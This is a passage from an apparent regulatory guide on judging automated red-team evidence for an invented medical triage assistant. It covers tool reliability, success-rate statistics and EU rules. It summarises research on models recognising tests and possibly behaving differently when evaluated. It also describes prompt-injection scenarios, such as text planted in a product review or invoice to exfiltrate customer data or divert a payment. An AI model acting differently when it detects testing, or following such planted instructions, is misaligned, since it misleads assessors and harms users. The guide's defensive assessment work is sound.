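Regulators responded by making tests harder to recognise. The EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions that drivers could reasonably meet in normal use. From September 2017, the EU required on-road tests for new models as well as laboratory ones. It first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, then lowered this to 1.43 times for new models in 2020. The allowance was partly for measurement error, since road tests are less precise, but it is reasonable to accept less precision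 in a test that the product can't easily detect.

An AI provider could easily build a defeat device, for example by applying stricter filters to requests from a testing laboratory's account. It could also create one by accident if its engineers forgot to copy the live settings to a separate test environment. The assessor can look for either problem by repeating some of the attacks through an ordinary customer account, without telling the provider when.

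### Whether AI models recognise tests

Even if the provider sets up everything honestly, the model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Models can pick up this ability in training, without anyone writing a rule for detecting tests as Volkswagen's engineers did.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. They showed each transcript to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or a live product. They chose the set that worked best for each model from a pool of 20 questions. A transcript's score was the share of questions the model answered with "evaluation".

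They summarised the scores as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. Companies have since released stronger models, which probably score higher.

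Li and colleagues also summarise measurements from 2025. Needham and colleagues had nine models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which the model acted as an agent. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure progress. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of scheming test runs. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

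A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so some researchers look at its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activity of six models. The classifier separated test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The models therefore represent some difference between the prompts, but part of it may be style or subject matter, since test questions tend to be tidier than real ones.

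Style also complicates the transcript studies. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which AI model had written the replies. A model may also recognise a test when asked without acting differently because of it. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly. But they also cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering internal signals linked to test awareness. Awareness therefore seems able to affect results, though nobody can convert an AUROC of 0.89 into a correction to an attack success rate.

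A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. It is therefore unclear in which direction to correct the test results.

How much this matters for red-teaming depends on the attack goal. Someone trying to steal a patient's record will often send messages that look like an attack, and a model that becomes suspicious and refuses is doing what the provider wants, so it matters much less whether the model thinks the sender is a tester or a thief. The danger is greater for failures in ordinary use. If a triage product responds carefully to neatly written test cases but carelessly to a rambling message from a worried parent, the report will make the product look better than it is.

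Testers have several ways to reduce the problem. OpenAI researchers proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. This makes the setting more realistic, but Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages and could still detect which family of models had written the original conversation. Researchers with access to a model's internals can suppress the signals linked to test awareness and see whether its behaviour changes, but a provider that rents its model can't. Li and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting awareness alongside safety, and have released software for this. A provider could use it to mix its test conversations with real ones that it may lawfully use. If the model can't tell them apart, the assessor has less reason to worry that it behaves differently when tested.

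### Which changes require a new assessment

An assessor also has to consider changes made after certification. Under the AI Act, a certificate for AI in a regulated product can last up to five years, and few language-model products keep the same model for that long. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after sale that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. *Recital 128*, in the European Commission's online text, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

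Where a notified body has issued a certificate under Annex VII, point 4.7 sets a lower threshold for notifying that body of changes. The provider must report any intended change that "could affect" compliance or the intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The European Commission's text also requires the provider to report such changes if it "otherwise becomes aware" of them. This seems to cover a supplier swapping the model without notice, but only once the provider finds out, which is another reason to run daily checks.

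Point 4.7 doesn't apply directly to medical devices, because it is not among the parts of Annex VII that the amended Article 43(3) extends to regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the amended text. Article 43(4) still applies to these products, but the procedure for reporting changes has to come from the legislation for each type of product. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to tell their notified body about planned substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices it covers. For some of the riskiest devices, the notified body must also approve changes to the device itself.

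The hard cases are ordinary software updates. CERRE suggests sorting changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system (including its instructions and tools), the safeguards, or the organisation (for instance, in who supervises the system). It also points to two questions in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act: whether an update introduces new ways to attack a product, and whether it makes known risks more likely or more harmful. Medical devices fall outside that law, but the questions suit a red-team report well. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing its own guidelines on substantial modification.

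CERRE also describes a problem that testing each product separately would miss. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risks of surgery and feeds the estimates into others that advise on anaesthetics and watch for complications. The first provider updates its system within its approved limits. The estimates improve, but they now fall outside the range for which the other providers validated their systems. The system that watches for complications may then perform worse, even though it has not been changed.

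Providers can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), pre-determined changes to systems that continue to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider set them out in the initial assessment and the technical documentation. Most language-model products don't learn after sale, because their parameters stay fixed between releases, so their providers have to rely on the general definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes that they foresaw or planned. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports similar guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, under which changes that the provider determined in advance and the initial assessment covered don't count as changes to the certified device.

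A provider might exploit this by writing that it "may replace the underlying model at any time" and then arguing that it had foreseen every later model. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, but argues that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Although a notified body can't assess a model that doesn't exist yet, it can assess a plan that specifies which parts may change, which tests the provider will repeat and what result would block the release. Automated red-teaming suits such a plan because repeating the test for every update is practical.

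### The triage assistant's missing version number

In the invented triage file, the red-team report gives the product's name and a test date seven months ago, but no version number. The assessor asks for the stored conversations and the provider's release log, which show that the tool attacked version 3.0. The provider wants to certify version 3.1, and the log lists four changes since the test.

| Change since the test (invented) | Effect on the evidence |
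|---|---|
| The supplier pointed its general model name to a newer model | All 1,000 attempts concern a model that the product no longer uses |
| The provider shortened the system instructions | Refusals that depended on the deleted sentences may not happen again |
| The assistant now accepts uploaded letters | The report doesn't cover instructions hidden in uploads |
| The provider loosened a filter after complaints about false alarms | Attacks that the filter stopped may now succeed |

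The new language model alone means that the report doesn't describe version 3.1. The assessor doesn't have to decide whether these changes are a substantial modification, because version 3.1 isn't on sale yet. EU guidance on product rules lets manufacturers keep test results for aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect, but a new language model can affect every response, so few of the results can be kept. The provider can still use the 12 successful attacks by trying them first on the new version.

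A new test would probably take the triage provider less time than arguing that the two models are similar. The test needs an afternoon of computing and some staff time to check the judge's verdicts, whereas Celotex had to find money in its development budget for a second fire test.

The assessor asks for a new run against version 3.1 through the patient app, with a dated model version and no updates until the run ends. The new attack goals include uploaded letters, and some of the test conversations use the wording of real patients. The assessor then repeats 20 of the attacks from an ordinary patient account without telling the provider when.

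The provider also submits a plan for later changes. Under this plan, the provider may adopt the supplier's next model if a new run stays within the limits in the risk file, including the 1% limit for patient records. It may correct spelling in the instructions without a new run. The plan doesn't cover new tools, so the provider would have to go back to the notified body before connecting the assistant to a hospital's appointment system.

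## Find out what the testing tool can and cannot detect

A new red-team run on the right version of the product may report almost no successful attacks, either because the product resists attack or because the tool is poor at attacking. The report looks much the same in both cases, so an assessor has to examine the tool to tell them apart, starting with what it consisted of on the day of the test.

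### What to record about the tool

A tool's provenance is the record of who made it, which version ran and which parts it used. Those parts often come from different companies, and some can change between runs.

| Part of the tool | Can the tester keep it unchanged? | Can an assessor inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software, by maker and version | Yes, by installing a numbered release; a tool that runs on the vendor's own servers may change without notice | Fully if the code is open, otherwise through the vendor's release notes |
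| Configuration: attack goals, methods switched on, number of attempts, instructions to the attacker model | Yes, by saving the file | Yes, if the provider hands the file over |
| Attack library: the stored techniques and examples that the tool draws on | Yes, if it comes with the release; no, if the tool downloads the latest copy before each run | Partly, since vendors may keep some of it secret |
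| Attacker model | Only with a dated version or a private copy, and suppliers withdraw old versions | Its messages, from the logs, but seldom the model itself |
| Judge, if it is an AI model | Only with a dated version or a private copy | Its verdicts, by comparing them with the stored conversations |

A tool's attacker model, judge model and method of searching for attacks can all change the result. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the choice of attacker and judge models made a large difference to the failure rate. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several search methods on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, giving each the same number of queries. The paper's own method, which keeps varying its attacks and must spread them over six categories of threat, found 47 weaknesses. An earlier automated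 method, AdvPrompter, found 23, fixed templates found 18 and human experts found 12. Wei and colleagues designed both the winning method and the scoring, so the gap may be smaller in independent tests. But a provider who had used the templates could truthfully have reported 18 weaknesses in a model that had at least 47.

The provider should be able to supply the release number, the saved configuration and the dated names of both models. If it can't say which attacker model ran, nobody can repeat the test or find out afterwards how good the tool was.

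### When the attacker model refuses to attack

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write an attack can look harmful. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares four red-teaming tools and uses GPT models to write the attacks, because some newer models may refuse.

A testing tool can fail to detect that its attacker model has refused to write an attack. If the model responds to its instructions with an apology and the tool does not recognise this as a refusal, the tool sends the apology to the target system as if it were an attack. The target system replies harmlessly because the message contained nothing harmful, and the judge records a failed attack. This weakens the test and makes the product look better by lowering the attack success rate.

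In the invented triage file, suppose the assessor reads the attack messages from the first report and finds that 180 of the 1,000 are refusals by the attacker model. These account for all five attempts at 36 goals, mostly about overdoses and self-harm. The 12 successes therefore came from 820 real attempts, which raises the rate from 1.2% to 1.5%. The correction is small, but the tool never tested 36 of the 200 goals, including some of the most important for a medical product.

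A tester who switches to a newer attacker model to get better attacks may get more refusals instead. A search for common phrases of apology will find most outright refusals in minutes. Attacks that are milder than the tool requested are harder to find, and someone has to read a sample of the messages to identify them.

Technical faults can distort the count in the same way. Zhou and colleagues point out that a timeout or a failed delivery doesn't show that the target resisted an attack, and they excluded eight invalid attempts and two incomplete ones from their results. A provider's report should likewise separate failed attacks from those that never took place.

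### What four tools found in the same 46 scenarios

Zhou and colleagues compared four automated attack tools, whereas most security benchmarks compare the AI systems under attack. They ran PyRIT, Dreadnode, Promptfoo and DeepTeam against ten open-source applications built by other developers, including an email assistant, a trading agent, an online shop and a banking assistant. In all ten, a language model can take actions, such as sending messages or placing orders.

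Each of the 46 scenarios sets an attack goal, a starting state and limits on what the attacker may do. In one of the shop scenarios, the attacker is a seller who can post a product review but can't see customers' orders. The goal is to make a customer's shopping agent email that customer's data to the seller.

The researchers ran every tool on every scenario three times, for a total of 552 runs. Before each run they restored the application to a saved state, so that the effects of one attack couldn't help the next. A tool could send up to ten messages when it had direct access to the agent, but had one attempt when it had to plant text for the agent to read later.

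A separate program for each scenario then checked the application's records to decide whether the attack had succeeded. In the shop scenario, it searched outgoing email for the customer's data. The tools' own verdicts didn't count, because an agent may say it sent the data when it sent nothing, or send the data without mentioning it. A judge that reads only the conversation can get both cases wrong, so a success rate based on such verdicts needs correcting.

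| Tool | Successful runs, out of 138 | Scenarios broken at least once, out of 46 | Missed, out of the 18 that some tool broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 3 |
| Dreadnode | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 3 |
| Promptfoo | 35 (25.4%) | 14 | 4 |
| DeepTeam | 29 (21.0%) | 12 | 6 |

These success rates are fairly generous, because Zhou and colleagues counted a run as successful if it achieved any part of its goal. PyRIT fully achieved the goal in 29 of its 35 successful runs, Dreadnode in 27 and Promptfoo in 25. Even so, the rates are far below the 85% that Dreadnode's own staff reported in their case study. The targets differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to ask how a tool performs when someone other than its developer checks the results.

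In Clawith and Commonly, two workplace applications where the attacker posts messages to a group, the tools together broke 8 of the 11 scenarios. They broke only 2 of 23 in four applications where the attacker has to leave text for the agent to find, such as a review or a forged log entry. We can't tell from these results whether the agents are better at ignoring planted text or the tools are bad at planting it, particularly with one attempt. This uncertainty matters for the invented triage assistant because it now accepts uploaded letters, and an attacker could plant instructions in a letter.

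### What the missed scenarios mean for a clean report

The four tools together broke 18 scenarios, so those 18 contain weaknesses that software can find. After three attempts per scenario, each tool had still missed 3 to 6 of the 18. If a product's one serious weakness resembled one of these 18 picked at random, a single tool would miss it 17% to 33% of the time, depending on the tool.

A provider that runs its tool only once should expect it to miss more. Three of the tools succeeded in 65% of their individual runs on the 18 scenarios, and DeepTeam in 54%. These percentages are rough estimates of d, a tool's chance of finding a serious weakness that exists. If an assessor starts with a 50% probability that such a weakness exists, one clean run should lower it only to about 26% with any of the three tools, or 32% with DeepTeam.

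Even these estimates probably overstate what the tools can detect. Every tool succeeded in every run of seven of the 18 scenarios, and a competent provider would probably have fixed such easy weaknesses before applying for certification. In the other 11, three of the tools succeeded in 42% of runs and DeepTeam in 24%. Excluding the easiest scenarios necessarily lowers the success rates, but the harder ones seem a better guide to the weaknesses left in a finished product.

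The 28 unbroken scenarios may also contain weaknesses that all four tools missed. Four of the 18 broken scenarios were broken in only one of 12 runs, which suggests that more runs would have broken others. Ecologists estimate how many species a survey missed with a formula called Chao2, which uses the number of species seen only once or twice. Applied to these results, it gives a rough estimate of five or six more breakable scenarios. The estimate is based on very few cases, but it would be surprising if there were none.

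Some of the failed attacks nearly succeeded. In a banking scenario, Promptfoo planted text in an invoice to divert the payment. The assistant chose the attacker as payee and asked the user to confirm, but the run ended there because the script included no user reply. Zhou and colleagues counted the attack as a failure because no money had moved, though a busy customer might have confirmed the payment. The success rate doesn't show near misses like this, so an assessor has to look for them in the logs.

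Adding a second tool helps somewhat. PyRIT and Dreadnode together broke 17 scenarios, and Promptfoo broke the remaining one. DeepTeam added nothing, because the other three had each broken all 12 of its scenarios. But some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than a different method, so more runs with the same tool might have done as well. Zhou and colleagues describe a successful Promptfoo attack on a scenario that Promptfoo had missed in all three of its counted runs.

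Neither option is expensive. Zhou and colleagues estimate that PyRIT's use of AI models costs between half a cent and two cents per run at the price of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, or less than $3 for all 138 runs. Connecting a new tool to the product probably costs much more in staff time.

An assessor shouldn't apply these figures directly to another product. The targets ran on small models, GPT-4.1 mini in eight applications and Claude Haiku 4.5 in two, and a stronger model may resist attacks that worked on them. Three repetitions are too few to show how reliably an attack that succeeded once would succeed again. A determined attacker would send many more than ten messages, so a higher limit might have broken more scenarios. The researchers also simulated some outside services and wrote the software that connected each tool, and a vendor might have written better software for its own tool.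 For the same reasons, the ranking of the tools means little. On the more detailed score that separates PyRIT from Dreadnode, PyRIT led in two repetitions and Dreadnode in the third. But all four tools missed weaknesses that another tool could find, so a provider who relies on a clean report should have to show that its own tool would have done better.

### Tool qualification in aviation

Aircraft manufacturers have long used software to check other software, and their regulators have had to decide when to trust the results. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, and its companion on tools, DO-330, date from December 2011. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, accepts them as one way of complying with the law in its guidance *AMC 20-115D* (2017).

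According to FAS, a forum that answers questions from industry about these standards, a tool needs qualification if a manufacturer uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a process in the standard "without its output being verified". Tool qualification means showing that the tool is reliable enough for this use. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a company that sells such tools, quotes DO-178C's aim that the tool should give confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces.

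Manufacturers can therefore either check the output or qualify the tool. In red-teaming, someone can check the successful attacks by reading the 12 conversations in the triage file and confirming that the assistant misbehaved, whatever the quality of the tool. Reading the other 988 attempts can reveal attacks that the judge misclassified, but not attacks that the tool never tried. So a provider that relies on a clean result is relying on the tool, and under aviation's rule it would have to qualify the tool.

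The amount of evidence required depends on what could go wrong. DO-178C grades aircraft software from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor. It grades tool qualification from level 1, the strictest, to level 5. According to Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, a tool that could insert an error into level A software needs level 1 qualification. A tool that could miss an error but not insert one generally needs level 5. If the manufacturer also uses that tool to justify dropping another check, the requirement rises to level 4 for software graded A or B.

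A red-teaming tool would fall under the lighter requirements because it can't insert an error into the triage assistant. But a provider may cite a clean automated run as its reason for not hiring nurses to test the assistant by hand. The provider is then relying more heavily on the tool, so it's reasonable to ask for more evidence that the tool works. An assessor can check for this reliance by asking which tests the provider skipped because it had the tool.

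FAS explains that at levels 1 to 4, the standards also require qualification of software used to develop or verify a tool if nobody verifies that software's output. Similarly, if a red-teaming vendor uses another AI model to check its judge's verdicts, somebody still has to check the second model. Aviation drops the requirement for supporting software at level 5, so tools that matter less don't need an endless chain of evidence.

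Qualification doesn't last if the tool changes. EASA expects manufacturers to analyse the effect of any change to a verification tool they qualified under the previous standard, or to its operating environment, and then to verify or qualify the tool again. A red-teaming tool with a rented attacker model could need this every few months if the model changes that often.

Aviation tools are easier to assess in one respect, because many of them check something that has a known correct answer, such as whether a set of tests has run every line of a program. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to make a language model misbehave, so a vendor can't show that its tool finds them all, but it could show that the tool finds particular types of weakness at a measured rate.

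### Simulations of automated vehicles

Manufacturers of automated vehicles test driving software in simulated traffic because they can't drive enough real kilometres. No simulation matches the road exactly, so EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires a credibility assessment before an approval authority relies on simulated results.

The manufacturer must store every version of the software that produced certification data and be able to trace each result to its version. It must list the simulation's assumptions and known limits, compare its output with real measurements, and show that the simulation's users are suitably trained. If the simulation depends on another company's product, the manufacturer must explain why it trusts that product, much as a red-team tester might have to explain their choice of attacker model. If the simulation has random elements, the manufacturer must measure how much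 results vary and be able to rerun a case exactly. Rented language models seldom allow an exact rerun, but a tester can at least resend the stored attacks.

All this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the authority reviews. The authority may also run its own physical tests. A tool may need anything from no assessment to a full one, depending on how badly an error could hurt someone and how much the simulated results influence the vehicle.

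The assessment ends by defining an "envelope", the conditions under which the tool can support an approval. A red-teaming tool could have one too. For the triage assistant, it might cover conversations of up to ten messages, in English and German, typed into the patient app, and exclude uploaded letters. A clean result would then count as evidence only within those limits. This would help an assessor more than a general statement that the tool is good.

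Under the Regulation, approval also "may not be based solely on computer simulations", and the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests itself. One of these checks that the vehicle stays in its lane for at least five minutes, including when another vehicle drives close beside it. The AI Act has no such rule for red-teaming, but an assessor can apply the same principle by requesting some human testing alongside the automated run.

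These requirements look settled. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly to add technical requirements for automated valet parking, but left the credibility assessment unchanged. A UN regulation on driver assistance systems has its own principles for assessing simulations.

Red-teaming lacks the physical measurements that this system depends on. A car maker can brake a real car and see whether the simulated one stops at the same point. An AI provider can't compare its tool with real attackers before the product is on sale, because nobody has attacked the product yet, but it can check whether the tool finds known weaknesses.

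### Yearly tests of payment-card scanners

The payment-card industry has tested its tools this way for years. Its Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) sets security rules for businesses that handle card payments. PCI SSC's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) explains that one of these rules requires evidence of passing scans of a business's internet-facing systems by an approved scanning vendor. A report generated largely by software therefore already counts as compliance evidence, and the triage provider wants the same for its red-team report.

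PCI SSC's *Become an ASV*, a guide for applicants, describes the test that vendors must pass to be approved. The council maintains a network that resembles a typical customer's and has deliberately introduced vulnerabilities and misconfigurations into it. The vendor scans the network and reports what it found in an executive summary and a detailed report. The test also covers the vendor's staff. Before the scan, a council representative phones the vendor and acts as a customer, to see whether the vendor can work out which systems need scanning.

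Under PCI SSC's *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors* (2017), vendors must pass an independent laboratory's test again every year. A vendor that hasn't passed 30 days after its renewal date appears in red on the public list. After 90 days the council removes it, and after 120 days it must submit a new application. The council doesn't recognise scans from companies that aren't on the list. Between tests, vendors must control changes to their scanning software, and they must keep scan results for at least three years.

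PCI SSC's *Approved Scanning Vendors* page warns that approval shows only that a vendor met the programme's requirements. A vendor could also tune its scanner to the test network, because the network is similar each year.

The method would be less reliable for red-teaming tools. Ordinary scanners look mainly for flaws that are already catalogued, so a test network can contain a fair sample of them. Weaknesses in language models are less standard and depend heavily on the product. GreyZone could serve as a shared test network, because Zhou and colleagues are publishing its applications and scenarios. But vendors can download it too, so a tool may score well on it next year only because its vendor tuned it to that network. There appears to be no list of approved red-teaming tools comparable to the council's, so for now an assessor has to arrange a smaller test for each product.

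### Plant known weaknesses and count how many the tool finds

The provider, or a laboratory working for it, can run this test on a copy of the product:

1. Set up a copy of the target system with invented patients, so that no attack can leak real data.
2. Have someone who doesn't operate the red-teaming tool plant a set of weaknesses, and confirm by hand that each one can be exploited. Otherwise the tool could lose marks for missing a weakness that doesn't exist.
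3. Run the tool with the same version, configuration and number of attempts as in the real test, without telling its operator what to look for.
4. Check each find against the system's records, as Zhou and colleagues did. A planted patient record can contain a made-up reference number that appears nowhere else, so a simple search will confirm a leak.
5. Divide the number of weaknesses found by the number planted, separately for each type of attack goal.

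In the triage assistant, an engineer could delete a safety instruction, switch off a filter in one language, or let the model open records it shouldn't see. Faults the provider has already fixed are especially useful because they are real mistakes. The test will also expose an attacker model that refuses to carry out certain attacks, since the tool will miss the weaknesses those attacks would have revealed.

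Suppose the engineer plants 20 weaknesses in a copy of version 3.1, and the tool finds 14. All the figures are invented.

| Type of planted weakness | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other patients' records | 8 | 7 |
| Missing or weakened safety instructions | 6 | 5 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in uploaded letters | 6 | 2 |

The 70% total combines very different results for patient records and uploaded letters. If the tool's real run finds no way to obtain patient records, an assessor who began at 50% can lower the probability of such a weakness to about 11%. For uploaded letters, a clean run lowers the probability only from 50% to 40%, so the provider has hardly any evidence that letters are safe.

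An assessor can also use the counts to estimate how many real weaknesses remain. If the tool finds 70% of the planted weaknesses and 7 real ones, the product probably started with about 10 real ones, and the tool missed about 3. This assumes that real weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones. They are probably harder to find, because engineers can plant only the weaknesses they think of, so 3 is more likely to be too low than too high.

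Twenty weaknesses is also a small sample. A tool that finds 86% of such weaknesses on average would still find all 20 about one time in 20, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out a tool that misses one in seven. The figures for each type are even less certain. They can show whether a tool mostly works, but the difference between 7 out of 8 and 5 out of 6 means little.

A provider that rents its model can plant weaknesses in the instructions, filters and connected tools, but not in the model, so the test gives little evidence about faults from the model's training. A provider that chooses all the planted weaknesses can also choose easy ones. The notified body should approve the list or, better, add several weaknesses of its own and replace them each time. It can ask for the whole exercise under its power to require further tests. Planting and confirming 20 weaknesses might take an engineer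 several days, which is more work than running the tool but not much for a medical product.

In the triage case, the assessor accepts the tool for attacks on patient records and for attacks that exploit weak safety instructions. For uploaded letters, the provider must use a human tester or a tool that finds more of the planted weaknesses. The provider must also rerun the 36 goals about overdoses and self-harm with an attacker model that will write the attacks.

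## Work out what the reported success rate means

The new run on version 3.1 of the invented triage assistant will produce a success rate, which the assessor will compare with the limits in the provider's risk file. The comparison is useful only if the assessor knows what the rate measures and how far it could be from the truth. The first report's figures, 12 successes in 1,000 attempts, are enough to show how to work this out. It's simplest to take them as reported and deal later with the 180 attempts in which the attacker model refused to write an attack.

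### What a success rate estimates

A success rate describes the attacks in one test, but the assessor wants to know how likely other attacks are to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability depends on which goals attackers pursue, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack, such as how many attempts the attacker gets. If a tester changes any of these, the rate estimates a different probability.

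Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and both tests measure those quantities validly. For example, two-year survival on a new drug isn't comparable with three-year survival on an old one, however large the trials were. A test isn't valid if its goals don't represent the harm in question or its judge often errs. The same conditions apply when an assessor compares a rate with a limit.

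Chouldechova and colleagues draw their examples from published tests of old models, mainly Llama 2 from 2023. Those success rates are weak evidence about today's products, but testers can make the same mistakes with any model.

It also matters whether a claim covers only the goals tested or all goals like them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of a report by the US standards agency, makes this distinction for benchmarks. A model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions is easier to estimate precisely than its accuracy on all similar questions, because the broader estimate must account for the other questions the evaluator might have picked. A provider can honestly claim that attacks achieved few of the 200 goals on its list, but patients need a claim about all similar goals because attackers won't limit themselves to that list.

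### Goals that would harm nobody

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study by Chu and colleagues, who wrote 160 prompts meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. Even without any disguise, the prompts succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and up to 94% of the time in some categories.

Those rates are less alarming once one reads the prompts. One asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and another asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in the political activities category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in that category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly break the policy, and answering two clearly wouldn't. The other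 seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it.

Badly chosen goals could make the triage result too high or too low. If one goal is to make the assistant discuss overdoses, the judge may count correct advice on what to do after an overdose as a successful attack. A provider could also pad its list with goals that no attack is likely to achieve. Adding 200 of them, with five attempts each, would halve the success rate to 0.6% without making the assistant any safer. Someone with clinical knowledge can read 200 goals in an hour or two and decide whether achieving each one would harm a patient.

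Many reports also break the rate down by type of harm, but a higher rate for one type doesn't necessarily mean the product is weaker there. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers rarely make the goals equally difficult across types, so the goals for one type may be far easier than those for another. If attacks on the triage assistant succeed more often against patient records than against urgency ratings, the reason may be that the provider wrote easier goals for records.

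### One attempt or 392

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack method achieved 89% of its goals on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method called GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the newer method had far more chances to succeed. GCG refined its attack on each goal over 500 steps, but Huang and colleagues collected only one response to the final version. For their own method, they collected 392 responses per goal, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. With 392 chances, an attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts will succeed at least once 98% of the time. The higher success rate may therefore be due more to the extra chances than to a better method.

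Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well repeating a prompt works on its own. They sent Chu's 160 prompts, undisguised, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses very random. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The best of the 17 specialised attack methods in Chu's study reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge, and most of the others were below 60%.

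If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At the triage assistant's 1.2% success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The provider's "98.8% safe" figure is therefore compatible with a 70% success rate for persistent attackers.

The 70% assumes that all goals are equally easy, which is unlikely. Suppose the logs show that all 12 successes fell on five of the 200 goals, with the attacker model succeeding in 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 of its five attempts at each. When one attempt at a goal succeeded, any other attempt at that goal had about an even chance of succeeding. The correlation within goals is then about 0.5, where 0 means that attempts at the same goal are no more alike than attempts at different goals, and 1 means that they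 always have the same result.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models such differences by giving each goal its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution. Researchers can fit this model to a few attempts per goal and use it to predict the result of many. With an average success probability of 1.2% and a correlation of 0.5, the model predicts that 100 attempts per goal would achieve only about 6% of the goals, because a few goals would be easy and the rest nearly impossible.

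Five successful goals are too few to show that the Beta distribution fits, so the 6% is a rough figure. The assessor also needs the number of successes for each goal, because the total of 12 can't show whether persistence works on most goals or only a few. If it works on most, the provider should limit how often a user can try, but if it works on only a few, the provider should fix those weaknesses first.

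### How far chance could move the result

If the provider ran the same test again, it would probably not get exactly 12 successes. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true rate in about 95% of tests. If all 1,000 attempts were independent, the interval would run from roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. If the limit in the risk file is 2%, the measured 1.2% is below it, but the interval extends slightly above it, so the true rate could still be over the limit.

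Five attempts at one goal aren't independent, and they provide less information than single attempts at five goals. The effective sample size allows for this:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of attempts, m the number of attempts per goal and r the correlation within goals. With 1,000 attempts, five per goal and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1,000 ÷ 3, or about 333. The interval widens to between 0.3% and 3.0%, so a true rate above 2% is now quite plausible.

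More attempts at the same goals would barely improve the precision of the estimated success rate. If the provider made 20 attempts at each of the 200 goals, its 4,000 attempts would be equivalent to only about 381 independent ones. Five attempts at each of 800 goals would also total 4,000 but be equivalent to 1,333. Some repetition is still useful for finding out which goals are achievable, because a single response can be unrepresentative. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response from a Llama model matched the majority of 20 responses for only 92.5% of prompts.

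If the limit applies to goals instead of attempts, the measured rate is 2.5%, because the attacker model achieved five of the 200 goals. The interval is about 0.8% to 5.7%, so the measured rate exceeds a limit of 1%, but the true rate may not. The risk file should therefore specify in advance whether the measured rate or the upper end of the interval has to stay below the limit. The upper end seems better for safety, because a provider then can't pass by running a test too small to find much.

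These intervals aren't valid for a tool like Microsoft's CART, which concentrates on weak spots as it runs. The provider can use such a tool to find faults and then estimate the rate with a separate set of goals chosen in advance.

### When the judge errs

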